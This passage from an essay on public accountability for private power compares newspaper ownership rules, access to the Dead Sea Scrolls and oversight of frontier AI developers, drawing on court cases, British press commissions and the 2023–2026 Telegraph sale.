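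Chief Justice Morrison Waite upheld the fine by reviving a rule from the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale. The owner of a private wharf could charge whatever customers would pay, unless it was the only wharf in the port. In that case it became "affected with a public interest" and the charges had to be reasonable. Waite reasoned that people who put their property to such a use give the public an interest in it, and must accept public control to the extent of that interest for as long as the use continues.

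Besides capping prices, the Illinois rules required warehouse managers to post a sworn weekly statement of the grain they held and file a copy for the public. Anyone who stored grain could inspect it and its records. Any person could complain in writing to the county court, which could revoke the licence if the complaint was proved. That comes close to satisfying the three-part test, because outsiders could see what the warehouses held, bring them before a court and have them put out of business.

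*Munn* also shows where premise 3 is vulnerable. Waite pointed out that courts could already decide whether a charge was reasonable if no statute set one, so ordinary law offered some protection, though not much to a farmer who had overpaid by a cent a bushel. Once a legislature fills such a gap, premise 3 is no longer true for that industry. Whether it holds depends on the time and place, and for AI it has to be checked again after each new law.

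People disagreed from the start about how far the doctrine reached. In their petition for a rehearing, in the Lone Dissent archive of court briefs, the warehouse owners said the ruling had sent "a chill of apprehension" through American business. Justice Joseph Bradley read the doctrine narrowly, as applying to a "practical monopoly" that citizens have to use, according to vLex's *Affected With a Public Interest*. On his reading, it would cover an AI model that was the only one able to find flaws in hospital software, but not a chatbot with five close rivals.

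### Leaving and complaining

Customers who can go elsewhere may not need a court to hold an owner to account. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two responses to a failing organisation. People can leave ("exit"), as when a reader cancels a subscription, or complain in the hope of improvement ("voice"). The two can work together, because a credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective.

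Exit (customers leaving) and voice (customers complaining) can work against each other. Exit shows managers that something is wrong without telling them what, and the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the shippers who would have complained loudest had switched to road and public money covered the railways' losses. Microsoft and Meta, which have cut their use of Claude, are among the customers best placed to get an explanation from Anthropic. The smaller users who stay have less influence.

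For ordinary uses of AI, exit still works fairly well, because a business that dislikes one chatbot can try another. Kolodny also considers a relationship less objectionable when people can easily escape it. Exit doesn't work when only one developer has the capability, or when the person harmed was never a customer.

### Objections to the forum itself

Someone can accept all three premises and still think an outside forum would do more harm than good. Pettit suggests that complaints about private domination should often be directed at the state, for making inadequate laws, and need not imply that the owner has behaved badly. On this view, the owner owes people an account and the state owes them a forum to hear it.

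Making private owners answer to the state worries anyone who sees them as a check on it. A newspaper that has to justify its stories to a minister cannot do its job. Republican political theorists share the worry, since a state strong enough to protect people from private power is strong enough to dominate them. Pettit's answer is to divide the state's power among courts, independent agencies and elected bodies, and to protect the media and the right to protest. Waite's was that voters who dislike a legislature's rules should go to the polls, but foreigners cannot do that. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Britain began to assess the harm that losing frontier models would do. The objection is a strong reason to keep ministers away from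 editorial decisions and from what models may say, but a much weaker reason to reject oversight by a court that hears both sides.

Another doubt is whether outsiders are competent to judge, or can be trusted with secrets. Konwinski answers that safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that this requires more people to look for them. This answers the doubt about competence better than the one about secrecy, because a leaked recipe for a pathogen cannot be undone. Illinois partly solved the secrecy problem for its warehouses by giving the public summary figures and each customer the records of their own grain. A developer could similarly publish its test results and show the dangerous details only to a few vetted assessors.

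The main objection in American debate in 2026 was that regulation protects large companies from small ones. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily meet.

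The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said so. Amodei replied on X that the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely was false. He argued that the cost of computing concentrates power in AI with or without regulation, that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do, and that Anthropic's proposals would favour challengers by testing frontier models more rigorously than others. Sacks answered that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize" and that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, with models queuing for approval while China raced ahead.

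Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though chains probably find compliance easier. How much easier depends on the rule. If a compulsory test cost $10 million, that would be 2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and about 0.015 per cent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same complaint, that only rich companies could afford independent testing.

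Exemptions can remove most of that burden. Amodei's post overstates California's exemption, though. It says SB 53 leaves out smaller companies completely, but the law exempts them only from the heavier duties. Amodei also runs one of the companies with most to gain from badly designed rules. Sacks's charge is therefore a good reason to examine who pays for each rule, but it does not show that every rule entrenches the leading companies.

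Sacks's alternative, wide distribution, would address the need for a forum by leaving no single holder to question. It suits capabilities that are safe for anyone to have. For dangerous ones, it avoids relying on a developer that might decide badly, but nobody can withdraw the model once it has been distributed.

A forum can also ask for too much. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, describe officials who joke that they spend half their time explaining what they intend to do and the other half explaining why they haven't done it. They list four signs of overload:

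- The demands take up an extraordinary amount of time and energy.
- Many of the criteria contradict one another.
- The standards go far beyond good practice in comparable bodies.
- The standards encourage people to game them or lose sight of the real goal.

Officials under frequent assessment may become better at passing assessments without becoming better at their work, which some scholars call the accountability trap. But Bovens and colleagues add that, historically, too little accountability has been the bigger concern. Frontier AI developers have few binding duties and are, in general, nowhere near overloaded. Still, one bad rule is enough to create the trap. If a law rewards a passing score on a fixed safety test, developers will train their models for the test.

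### Newspapers, scrolls and AI models

The argument does not apply equally to every holder.

| Step | Newspaper | Dead Sea Scrolls | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discretion over vital interests | Rarely for one title, more often for a dominant group | Yes, for a small number of scholars | Yes, where one developer has a critical capability |
| 2. Power must be contestable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
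| 3. Existing remedies fall short | Partly | Yes | Mostly for outsiders, less for customers |
| 4. Outside forum owed | Over ownership, not content | Yes | Yes, for some decisions |

The case for a forum with power over the owner's decisions is weakest for newspapers, because readers can usually switch papers and people can sue a paper that defames them. The remaining concern is the influence of an owner who controls much of a region's news, and how far owners use that influence is an empirical question. Pettit accepts that a free society may need limits on who controls the mass media. Such limits do not make editors answerable to officials.

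The scrolls affected far fewer people, but they fit the premises best. The editors had no shareholders, and for decades scholars had nowhere else to go, because the few institutions that held photographs of the fragments kept them closed to most researchers until the Huntington Library in California opened its set in September 1991. Most of the objections also carry little weight here. Other specialists were competent to judge the editors' work, the 2,000-year-old texts contained nothing dangerous to reveal, and the editors were not protecting anyone from the state. The main argument for the editors was that careful editing takes time, which justifies a deadline but not a monopoly. The premise most open to challenge is that access to a manuscript is a vital interest, though it plausibly was for someone whose career depended on it.

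Whether an AI developer owes the public an account depends more on the decision than on the company. A developer can leave changes to its chatbot's tone, or a delay in giving free users a new feature, to the market. But when it decides whether to release a model that can attack hospitals' computers, many of the people at risk have no contract with it, no shares in it and no vote where it is based. The objections about secrecy and state power are also most serious for these decisions, so the design of the forum that reviews them matters as much as having one.

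## Limits on who may own: newspapers

If the public has a say over who owns newspapers but not over what they print, the best time to use it is when a paper changes hands. Under ownership rules, a minister, regulator or court decides who may own a paper, then leaves the owner to run it. In Britain, demand for such rules grew out of a quarrel between politicians and a few very rich proprietors.

### The press barons and two commissions

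By 1930 Lord Rothermere, who controlled the Daily Mail, and Lord Beaverbrook, who controlled the Daily Express, were using their papers to campaign for a tariff wall around the British Empire. Rothermere refused to support the Conservative leader, Stanley Baldwin, unless he was told the names of at least eight or ten of Baldwin's future ministers. Baldwin made the demand public. On 17 March 1931, while the two proprietors were backing a rival candidate in a London by-election, Baldwin told a meeting that they wanted "power without responsibility—the prerogative of the harlot throughout the ages". The official Conservative candidate won two days later, which suggests that the papers had less influence on voters than politicians feared.

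The complaint led to official inquiries only after the Second World War. In the United States, Henry Luce's company, Time Inc., paid for most of the work of the Commission on Freedom of the Press, a group of scholars led by Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago. *A Free and Responsible Press* (1947), the commission's report, counted 1,750 English-language dailies, down from 2,600 in 1909. Only 117 cities, about one in twelve of those with a daily, still had competing papers. The commission warned that if the few people in control kept serving the public badly, the government would step in, and even the First Amendment's protection of the press would not stop it.

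The Commission still didn't want the government to break up large publishers. Large organisations could supply more news than small ones, and a department with the power to split a publisher could use that power against a critic. The Commission wanted antitrust law to keep the market open to new papers and hoped that publishers would reform themselves, though its own evidence was discouraging. The American Society of Newspaper Editors had a code of ethics whose only penalty was expulsion. Soon after adopting the code, the society examined a member's gross malpractice, deliberated at length and dropped the case.

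Britain's Royal Commission on the Press (1947–49), chaired by the philosopher W. D. Ross, began with a National Union of Journalists resolution that Labour MPs took up. *The 1947-49 Royal Commission on the Press* (Irving, 2012) reports that the commission considered evidence from 182 witnesses and found nine national dailies selling 28.5 million copies a day in a country of 48.6 million people. The Spectator (1949) quoted the commission's main conclusion, that there was "nothing approaching monopoly in the Press as a whole". The number of national morning papers had fallen from 12 to 9 in 27 years, and the number of provincial ones from 41 to 25, but the five chains owned fewer daily and Sunday papers in 1948 than in 1929.

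The Commission could get most of the information it wanted. It established, for example, that Rothermere controlled Associated Newspapers through a parent company in which he held 21 per cent of the ordinary shares and nobody else held more than 1 per cent. Beaverbrook's exact holding remained private, according to Socialist Standard's *Report on the press*.

The Commission decided that critics of newspaper chains had overstated their case. It looked at a handful of independent papers that had closed and blamed competition from a chain in only two cases. It therefore left existing groups alone, though it said it would deplore further expansion where they were already strong. It wanted chain papers to state their common ownership on the front page, and local monopolies to be referred to the new Monopolies Commission.

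The public learned of these findings mainly from the newspapers the Commission had examined. Hansard (1949), the record of parliamentary debates, includes the headlines that the minister Herbert Morrison read to the Commons. One, from the Evening Standard, a Beaverbrook paper, was "The newspapers are vindicated". Sir George Waters, a member of the Commission, protested that the report vindicated the organisation of the press but severely criticised its performance.

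### Self-regulation, from the Press Council to Leveson

Ross and his colleagues proposed a voluntary General Council of the Press with at least 25 members, a fifth of them from outside the industry, including the chairman. Publishers stalled until November 1952, when a Labour MP, C. J. Simmons, introduced a bill to create a council by law. The council that the publishers then set up in 1953 had no outside members and usually refused complaints from anyone whom a story didn't directly affect. A second Royal Commission threatened legislation again in 1962, and the publishers let outsiders in. The Leveson Inquiry's report describes this history as one of repeated complaints and repeated, similar remedies.

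Lord Justice Leveson, a senior judge, began that inquiry in 2011, after it emerged that the News of the World, a Murdoch paper, had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. By then the Press Complaints Commission, which publishers funded and which had no legal powers, had replaced the old council. In 2012 Leveson recommended that publishers again organise their own regulator, but that an independent body certify that it met set standards. The government created the certifying body, the Press Recognition Panel, by royal charter.

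To encourage publishers to join a certified regulator, Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which could have made a paper outside the scheme pay both sides' legal costs even after winning a case. Most national papers objected that the scheme amounted to state approval of the press, and in 2014 they set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has not sought recognition. The Panel recognised a smaller regulator, Impress, in 2016. In 2018 the government cancelled the second half of the inquiry, on relations between the press and the police. Section 40 never came into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

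IPSO does well on the first two parts of the three-part test, because it can investigate a complaint and make an editor answer it. It is weak on the third. It can order a correction and fine a paper up to £1 million, but it fined nobody in its first ten years, and a publisher can leave when its contract ends. Publishers had reason to fear state approval, given the long history of press licensing. But in 1953 and again after 1962 they reformed only under threat of a law, and they no longer faced such a threat once ministers had shelved section 40.

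### Approving the buyer

In the Monopolies and Mergers Act 1965, Parliament required newspaper proprietors to get a minister's consent to buy another paper if their papers would then sell a combined 500,000 copies a day. A sale without consent had no legal effect. The minister normally had to wait for a report from the Monopolies Commission, but could consent without one if the paper was losing too much money to survive. Rupert Murdoch used this exception in 1981 to buy The Times and The Sunday Times, after giving undertakings about the editors.

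The Enterprise Act 2002 reversed the earlier default, so a newspaper sale now goes ahead unless the culture secretary issues a public interest intervention notice, which names the considerations at stake. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then reports on competition, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, reports on the public interest. After reading both reports, the minister can clear the deal, accept undertakings from the buyer, or send the case back to the CMA for a longer investigation that may end in a ban.

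*Proposed acquisition of the Telegraph Media Group Holdings Limited by Axel Springer* (2026), a letter from the culture ministry (DCMS), lists four considerations: accurate presentation of news, free expression of opinion, a sufficient plurality of views, and a sufficient plurality of people controlling the media that serve each audience. The first two concern how the owner would behave, and Ofcom tests them by asking whether the buyer would be able to influence the paper and have an incentive to do so. The two plurality considerations depend on what else the buyer owns.

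### The sale of the Telegraph

Lloyds Banking Group took control of the Telegraph in June 2023 because the paper's owners, the Barclay family, had fallen behind on debts of about £1.2 billion. A joint venture called RedBird IMI then paid off £600 million of the debt and obtained an option to buy the paper. The American investment firm RedBird Capital had a minority share in the venture, and the majority belonged to International Media Investments (IMI), a fund owned by Sheikh Mansour, vice-president of the United Arab Emirates.

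The culture secretary issued a notice on RedBird IMI's bid for the Telegraph on 30 November 2023, citing accuracy and free expression, and Ofcom had until 11 March 2024 to report. The Telegraph's editor, Chris Evans, led what Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*, calls a newsroom revolt. The government responded by changing the law so that, since 13 March 2024, foreign states may not control or influence a British newspaper. RedBird IMI gave up its bid that spring.

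Ofcom's findings stayed secret for two and a half years, until the government published them in October 2026. Ofcom thought the takeover might operate against the public interest on free expression grounds and also had concerns about accuracy, according to LBC's *Telegraph takeover by UAE-backed group would have risked press freedom*. IMI objected that Britain had judged the bid "on its origin and not its conduct", according to *Abu Dhabi's IMI rejects UK Ofcom report into Telegraph bid* (2026) in The National, which IMI owns. IMI said Ofcom gave no weight to its offer of an editorial trust with a veto over the appointment and removal of the editor.

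IMI's objection to Ofcom's method is reasonable. Official guidance from 2004 says that evidence on accuracy is likely to come from past behaviour. Ofcom followed it in 2019, when it advised against a full investigation of investors in the Evening Standard and the Independent, partly because their purchases seemed to have had no editorial effect. In this case, IMI says, Ofcom wrote that it did not need to rely on the reported past behaviour of IMI's associated businesses. But a good record at an Emirati paper is weak evidence of how a fund owned by the UAE's vice-president would treat British reporting on the UAE.

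The 2024 law avoids this argument by ignoring conduct, so it treated a Norwegian state fund the same as an Emirati one. Publishers complained that it shut out harmless investment. In 2025 the government decided to let state-owned investors hold up to 15 per cent of a paper's shares and votes, provided they were passive and could not appoint directors or influence policy. MPs and peers then noticed that several states could each hold 15 per cent of the same paper. DCMS's *Media Mergers Legislation* (2025) called that danger remote but "not entirely theoretical" and set out draft rules to deal with it. The government also extended the merger regime to online news. Until then the law had covered only print, so Ofcom had to assess the Telegraph without considering its website.

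Three more bids followed. RedBird Capital tried again with IMI as a minority partner and withdrew in November 2025. The owner of the Daily Mail, the Mail on Sunday, Metro and The i Paper then offered £500 million. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, intervened in that bid in February 2026 on both plurality grounds, according to DCMS's *Update on the proposed acquisition of Telegraph Media Group Holdings* (2026). Before the regulators reported, the German publisher Axel Springer offered £575 million. Nandy declined in April to intervene in this one, and the sale went through on 30 June.

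The system blocked or deterred three buyers before finding a fourth, which left the paper without a settled owner for three years. It passes the first part of the three-part test because regulators can examine a bidder closely before the sale, and the third because the minister can stop the deal. The reasons for its decisions are harder to see. The ministry's letter to Axel Springer lists the considerations and states the outcome, but does not explain how one led to the other.

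Its other weakness is that it looks at an owner only once. When the deal was announced, Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, called editorial independence "sacrosanct" (Connor, 2026, *Germany's Axel Springer makes swoop to bag UK's Telegraph*). In December 2026 Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, warned in a long article about Döpfner's influence on opinion in Germany and now Britain (summarised in Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschlands gefährlichster Mann*, 2026). Even if Rusbridger is right, merger law offers no easy way to reopen the question now that the sale is complete.

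### American and European rules

American law has usually regulated newspaper owners indirectly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has no power over newspapers, but broadcasters need its licence. In 1975 it stopped granting licences to anyone who owned a daily newspaper in the same local market. It let most existing combinations continue and made only a few owners sell.

In 1996 Congress told the FCC to review its ownership rules regularly and drop those that no longer served the public interest. The FCC repealed the newspaper rule in 2017, reasoning that cable television and the internet had given people many other sources of news. A federal appeals court restored the rule, finding that the FCC had not properly studied how repeal would affect ownership by women and minorities. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the repeal. It found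 that the FCC had made a reasonable choice on the evidence it had, but did not decide whether the rule had been good policy.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that a news agency's membership rules broke antitrust law. More than 1,200 newspapers owned the Associated Press, which supplied its reports only to members. An applicant that competed with an existing member needed either that member's consent or a majority vote and a large payment, which would have been more than $400,000 for a new morning paper in Chicago. The Associated Press argued that the First Amendment protected it. Justice Hugo Black answered that freedom to publish is guaranteed, but "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing is not". The agency kept its owners and its business but could no longer shut out its members' competitors.

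The most recent approach is the European Union's Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025. It requires each member state to have a procedure for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism or editorial independence, but sets no limit on how much one owner may hold. The assessment must consider whether the outlets could survive without the merger. News outlets must also publish the names of owners who can influence them and how much they receive from state advertising. A government that wants a friendly owner to buy a critical paper will still run its own assessment, although the law provides for a European board of media regulators to give an opinion on mergers that affect the EU's internal market.

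### Making owners publish what they oppose

The state could also leave ownership alone and require owners to carry other people's views. The Hutchins Commission suggested a mild version, in which the victim of a false statement could obtain a retraction or a chance to reply instead of suing for damages. The US Supreme Court later let the government require broadcasters, but not newspapers, to carry replies.

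A Pennsylvania radio station broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him the free time to reply that FCC rules required. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rules. It reasoned that because there were fewer radio frequencies than people who wanted them, the government had to choose who got a licence and could require licence holders to share their frequencies, and that listeners' right to hear different views outweighed the broadcaster's right to exclude those views.

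Florida had a similar law for newspapers, and Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, used it to demand space in the Miami Herald to answer two hostile editorials. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court accepted that newspaper ownership had become concentrated and that it was hardly possible to start a rival paper, but it unanimously struck down the law. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a responsible press was desirable but that "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated". The Court reasoned that editors decide what goes into a paper, and that a paper required to print replies might avoid controversy to save the space.

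The Court did not mention *Red Lion* in *Tornillo*, and the two rulings are hard to reconcile on economic grounds, because a town in 1974 often had several radio stations and one newspaper. The cases differ in that the state had already chosen the broadcaster by granting a licence, while nobody needed its permission to print.

### Whether owners shape the news

All these rules assume that it matters who the owner is. The best-known test of that assumption found that it matters surprisingly little. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), began with the speeches of members of the US Congress in 2005. They picked out 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". For each phrase p they estimated how its use f changed with a member's politics y, measured by George W. Bush's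 share of the 2004 vote in the member's constituency:

f = a + b·y

They then counted the same phrases in 433 daily newspapers and worked out which y best fitted each paper's language:

slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

The sums run over all the phrases, and a phrase whose use depends strongly on politics (a large b) has more influence on the result. A paper's slant is, in effect, the political leaning of the constituency whose member of Congress would talk the way the paper writes.

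Gentzkow and Shapiro compared these scores with circulation by postal district. Papers with a right-leaning vocabulary sold better in Republican districts. The average paper had almost exactly the slant that would have maximised its profits. Readers' politics accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant between papers, and who owned them accounted for far less. Papers with the same owner tended to have similar slants, but the similarity largely disappeared when Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for location, because chains tend to own papers in the same region.

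*Local News and National Politics* (2019), by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, came to a different conclusion about television. Sinclair, a large, conservatively managed broadcaster, bought a group of local stations in September 2017. Martin and McCrain had transcripts of about 7.4 million segments from 743 stations, covering June to December of that year. They measured how news at the purchased stations changed after the sale and subtracted the change at other stations in the same cities, which covered the same events for the same audience. The purchased stations gave about three percentage points more of their time to national politics, an increase of roughly a quarter, and mostly cut local politics to make room. Their language moved to the right by about one standard deviation, a typical gap between one station and the average. The stations also lost a small number of viewers.

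Both results can be true. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated the influence of owners in general, and most newspaper chains seem to have let their papers suit local readers. The Royal Commission heard much the same from chain editors in 1949. Sinclair is unusual in producing political segments centrally and requiring its stations to run them. The average influence of owners can be close to zero even if a few owners act like Sinclair.

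A comparison of papers at a single moment cannot show what changed when an owner arrived, and controlling for region may remove some real influence along with the coincidence. Martin and McCrain observed the same stations before and after the sale, but followed them for only about four months afterward. If viewers had kept leaving, Sinclair might have retreated. But a segment made once and shown on dozens of stations is cheap, so it could be profitable even with a smaller audience. Many people also watch local television for the weather and sport, and may put up with politics there that they would not pay for in a newspaper.

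If this reading is right, a flat limit on the number of papers per owner is crude, because it catches chains that leave their editors alone and misses a single-minded owner of one paper. Ofcom's question about ability and incentive is better targeted, but to answer it officials must predict an owner's behaviour from thin evidence.

### Few possible owners for frontier AI

Britain could refuse three buyers for the Telegraph because a fourth had £575 million. Frontier AI developers cost vastly more, and most companies that could afford one already compete with it or supply it. Take a purchase of Anthropic by Google. When two firms with shares a and b merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by

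(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Measured by the five developers' shares of computing capacity at the end of 2025, the purchase would add 2 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 1,000 points, to the concentration index, raising it from about 2,200 to 3,200. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. If computing capacity is the right measure, ordinary competition law could already stop this purchase. However, neither competition law nor a newspaper-style test could supply another buyer.

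A test triggered by a sale would also miss most of the people who now hold the votes. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg founded their companies rather than buying them. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI before one bought the other, so the merger did not change who was in charge. The five decisions can also all change without any shares changing hands.

Two kinds of ownership rule would transfer more easily to AI companies, because they don't need a new buyer for the whole company. The first limits ownership by foreign states. MGX, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, has put money into OpenAI, and a government could require such investors to stay passive and keep their stakes below 15 per cent, as Britain does for newspapers. The second caps votes per person, which would shift control to other existing shareholders. At Meta, it would end Zuckerberg's majority, though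 the other shareholders might be less willing than a founder to accept a costly delay for safety.

The evidence on newspaper slant raises the question of whether AI owners influence their models' answers. Newspaper readers know roughly what their paper's politics are and can choose another. In July 2025 users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects, and xAI changed Grok's instructions. One episode can't show how much AI owners influence answers in general. A study like Martin and McCrain's would need a developer that changed hands while its rivals did not, and transcripts of its model's answers before and after the change.

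If a government tried to dictate those answers, the developer would cite *Tornillo*. The Supreme Court relied on that ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it treated a social media company's selection of posts as editing. *Red Lion* would help the government less, since no one needs a state licence to train a model. In the Associated Press case, the Court left the agency in the same hands and made it deal with newcomers on fair terms. That remedy avoids both compelled speech and the shortage of buyers.

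## Duties to give access: manuscripts, patents and AI models

Newspapers that the Associated Press turned away mainly wanted its reports, regardless of who owned the agency. A duty to give access addresses this kind of complaint by requiring whoever controls a resource to let others use it.

Every duty to give access has to specify who may use the manuscript, patented invention or AI model, on what terms, and who decides disputes between the holder and would-be users. Rule-makers most easily forget disputes, but a holder that judges its own refusals can accept the duty and still turn away anyone it likes.

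### Monks, booksellers and presidents

Medieval monasteries owned many of the books that scholars needed. Some monks had sworn not to lend them, and scribes wrote curses into the books against anyone who took them away. In 1212 a church council in Paris forbade such vows, because lending to people in need was one of the chief works of mercy, and it cancelled the curses. Each house was to keep some books for its own monks and lend others. The abbot decided which, so the holder still controlled what outsiders could borrow. One order's rules also told the librarian to lend only against a pledge of equal value.

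The University of Paris had more power over its booksellers. Students there copied their textbooks, or paid a scribe to copy them, from approved master copies called exemplars. Booksellers called stationers rented these out in sections, so that several people could copy one book at once. A list from 1275 gives the number of sections in each of 138 works and the rent per section. Booksellers had to post a bond to guarantee that they would follow the rules, according to History of Information's *The Earliest Surviving Statute Regulating the Paris Book Trade*, and from 1323 a stationer could not withdraw an exemplar without first informing the university. A stationer who broke the rules could lose his licence and the tax exemption that came with it.

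This arrangement does well on the three-part test. The university knew the stock and the prices, could question a stationer, and could end his business. As the stationers' main customer, it also had the expertise to judge them and an interest in low rents. English monarchs later used a booksellers' guild, the Stationers' Company, for nearly the opposite purpose, to keep some books out of circulation.

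American presidents owned their official papers until the 1970s. Abraham Lincoln's son gave his father's papers to the Library of Congress on condition that they stay closed until 21 years after his own death, so historians could not read them until 1947. When Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, he made an agreement with a government agency that would eventually have allowed his White House tapes to be destroyed. Congress passed a law to take control of the material, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1977. The government later paid Nixon's estate $18 million in compensation.

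The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made the official records of every president from 1981 onward public property. Anyone may request them five years after a president leaves office, although the president can keep certain categories closed for up to twelve. A person refused access during those years can appeal to the Archivist of the United States, who must reply in writing, with reasons, within 30 working days. This right is modest, because the Archivist runs the agency that refused access, but the Council of Paris gave scholars who were refused no comparable right.

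### Forty years of the Dead Sea Scrolls

Shepherds and archaeologists found the Dead Sea Scrolls in eleven caves between 1947 and 1956. The scrolls include more than 800 manuscripts, written between about 250 BC and AD 68, and very little other direct evidence survives from the Judaism of that period. In 1953 the government of Jordan gave a small international group of scholars the exclusive right to study and publish the scrolls.

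The first Dead Sea Scrolls were published reasonably fast. Virtual Qumran's *Publication and Controversy*, a Hebrew University page, records that the major texts from Cave 1 were in print by 1956 and those from the smaller caves by 1962. Publication of the thousands of fragments from Cave 4 was slower. The first volume appeared in 1968, and little followed.

Israel captured the scrolls in the 1967 war and let the team carry on, expecting it to finish soon. Lawrence Schiffman, a New York University professor who was among the scholars shut out, calls this naive in *Scholars, Scrolls and Scandals* (1994). By his account, some editors had more texts than anyone could publish in a lifetime. Some died and left their texts to students, who didn't publish them either, and the team refused to let anyone else see the unpublished texts. In the 1980s the chief editor, John Strugnell of Harvard, gave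 the Israeli authorities a timetable, but the team missed its deadlines and nobody could enforce them.

The two sides described the backlog differently. The Israel Antiquities Authority, the government agency in charge of the scrolls, said that 80 per cent of the material was in print. The Los Angeles Times article *Library Lifts Veil on Dead Sea Scrolls* gave the same figure for the scrolls' total contents, but reported that editors had published only about 20 per cent of the text surviving in fragments. Both figures can be right, because a few long, nearly complete scrolls make up much of the total.

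The monopoly also affected how people understood the texts. The team that Israel inherited was Christian, and Schiffman argues that the documents on Jewish law needed readers trained in that law. Outsiders with that training couldn't safely publish, because a fragment they hadn't seen might prove them wrong.

Hershel Shanks, editor of the American magazine Biblical Archaeology Review, made access to the scrolls a public cause in the mid-1980s. When Strugnell refused two scholars' request to see an unpublished text, Shanks printed the correspondence. He wanted the Authority to distribute photographs without waiting for finished commentaries. He argued that the editors were trustees for everyone whose heritage the scrolls illuminated. At a conference in 1985, Ben Zion Wacholder, a 67-year-old scholar, said that if he kept waiting patiently he would die before he saw the texts.

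Strugnell lost his post in late 1990 after making disparaging remarks about Judaism to an Israeli newspaper. His successor, Emanuel Tov of the Hebrew University, began reassigning overdue texts, and the team grew to 55 editors. Soon after these reforms began, outsiders broke the monopoly in two ways.

Wacholder and his colleague Martin Abegg, at Hebrew Union College in Cincinnati, reconstructed unpublished texts from the editors' own concordance. Four scholars had secretly compiled it for the team decades earlier, and about thirty copies went into private circulation in 1988. It listed the words in the texts along with the words next to them, so a computer could link one entry to the next and rebuild whole lines. Shanks's organisation, the Biblical Archaeology Society, published the first volume of reconstructed texts in September 1991. Strugnell called it stealing and said that about 20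 per cent of it was wrong.

Later that month the Huntington Library in California announced that it would open a complete set of photographs to scholars. Elizabeth Hay Bechtel, a philanthropist, had paid for them in the early 1980s in case war destroyed the originals. After a quarrel with the manuscript centre she had founded, she put the master negatives in a vault at the Huntington. The library became their owner after she died in 1987, but it did not list them in its catalogue of special collections, and outside scholars never thought to ask. William Moffett discovered the negatives when he became the library's director in 1990. In July 1991 Eugene Ulrich, one of the chief editors, asked the Huntington to hand them over and keep no copies.

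*Freeing the Dead Sea Scrolls* (Hodson, 1993) gives the fullest account of what followed. Sara Hodson was a curator at the Huntington, so this is the winning side's version, though a frank one. Moffett thought a court might stop the library if the editors had warning, so he went to the newspapers first, and on 22 September the story was on front pages across the United States.

Amir Drori, director of the Antiquities Authority, sent Moffett a fax threatening legal action. According to the news agency JTA, the Authority argued that it had allowed the photographs for safekeeping only, under a contract with the library. Moffett replied that the Huntington had no agreement with Israel. By 26 September the Authority had accepted open access "in principle". At the end of October it offered a compromise. Scholars could study and quote the photographs but had to promise not to publish complete texts,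 according to the Los Angeles Times article *Israelis Grant Wider Access to Dead Sea Scrolls*. A committee of Israel's parliament criticised the Authority at a hearing. In November Shanks's society announced two volumes of some 1,750 photographs, and Hodson reports that the Authority lifted its last ban within days. But according to Schiffman, the Authority was still asking scholars in 1994 to leave texts alone if another editor was working on them.

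### Whether the editors had a case

Press coverage mostly left out the reasons Tov's team had for its position. Ulrich compared the fragments to a huge jigsaw puzzle, which scholars had spent ten years sorting. Someone with only a few loose pieces couldn't tell whether they came from a biblical scroll or from a later work that quoted the Bible. Strugnell said that similar archives had commonly taken 50 to 100 years, and that the photographs were working documents that individual scholars had spent years on. Tov wanted to protect people who had only recently been given their texts. Exclusive rights had also been normal. Hodson points out that until the 1960s many research libraries, including the Huntington, let a single scholar edit a manuscript to prevent duplicated effort and poor editions.

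These arguments support a head start at most, and an editor who leaves a text to a favourite student is no longer protecting an investment. Events also went against the prediction that open access would ruin careful work. By August 2000 a team of 60 had published 30 official volumes and expected to finish the last nine within a year. Tov's reforms began before the Huntington release, so the release can't be the only reason for this speed, but it clearly did not stop the official edition.

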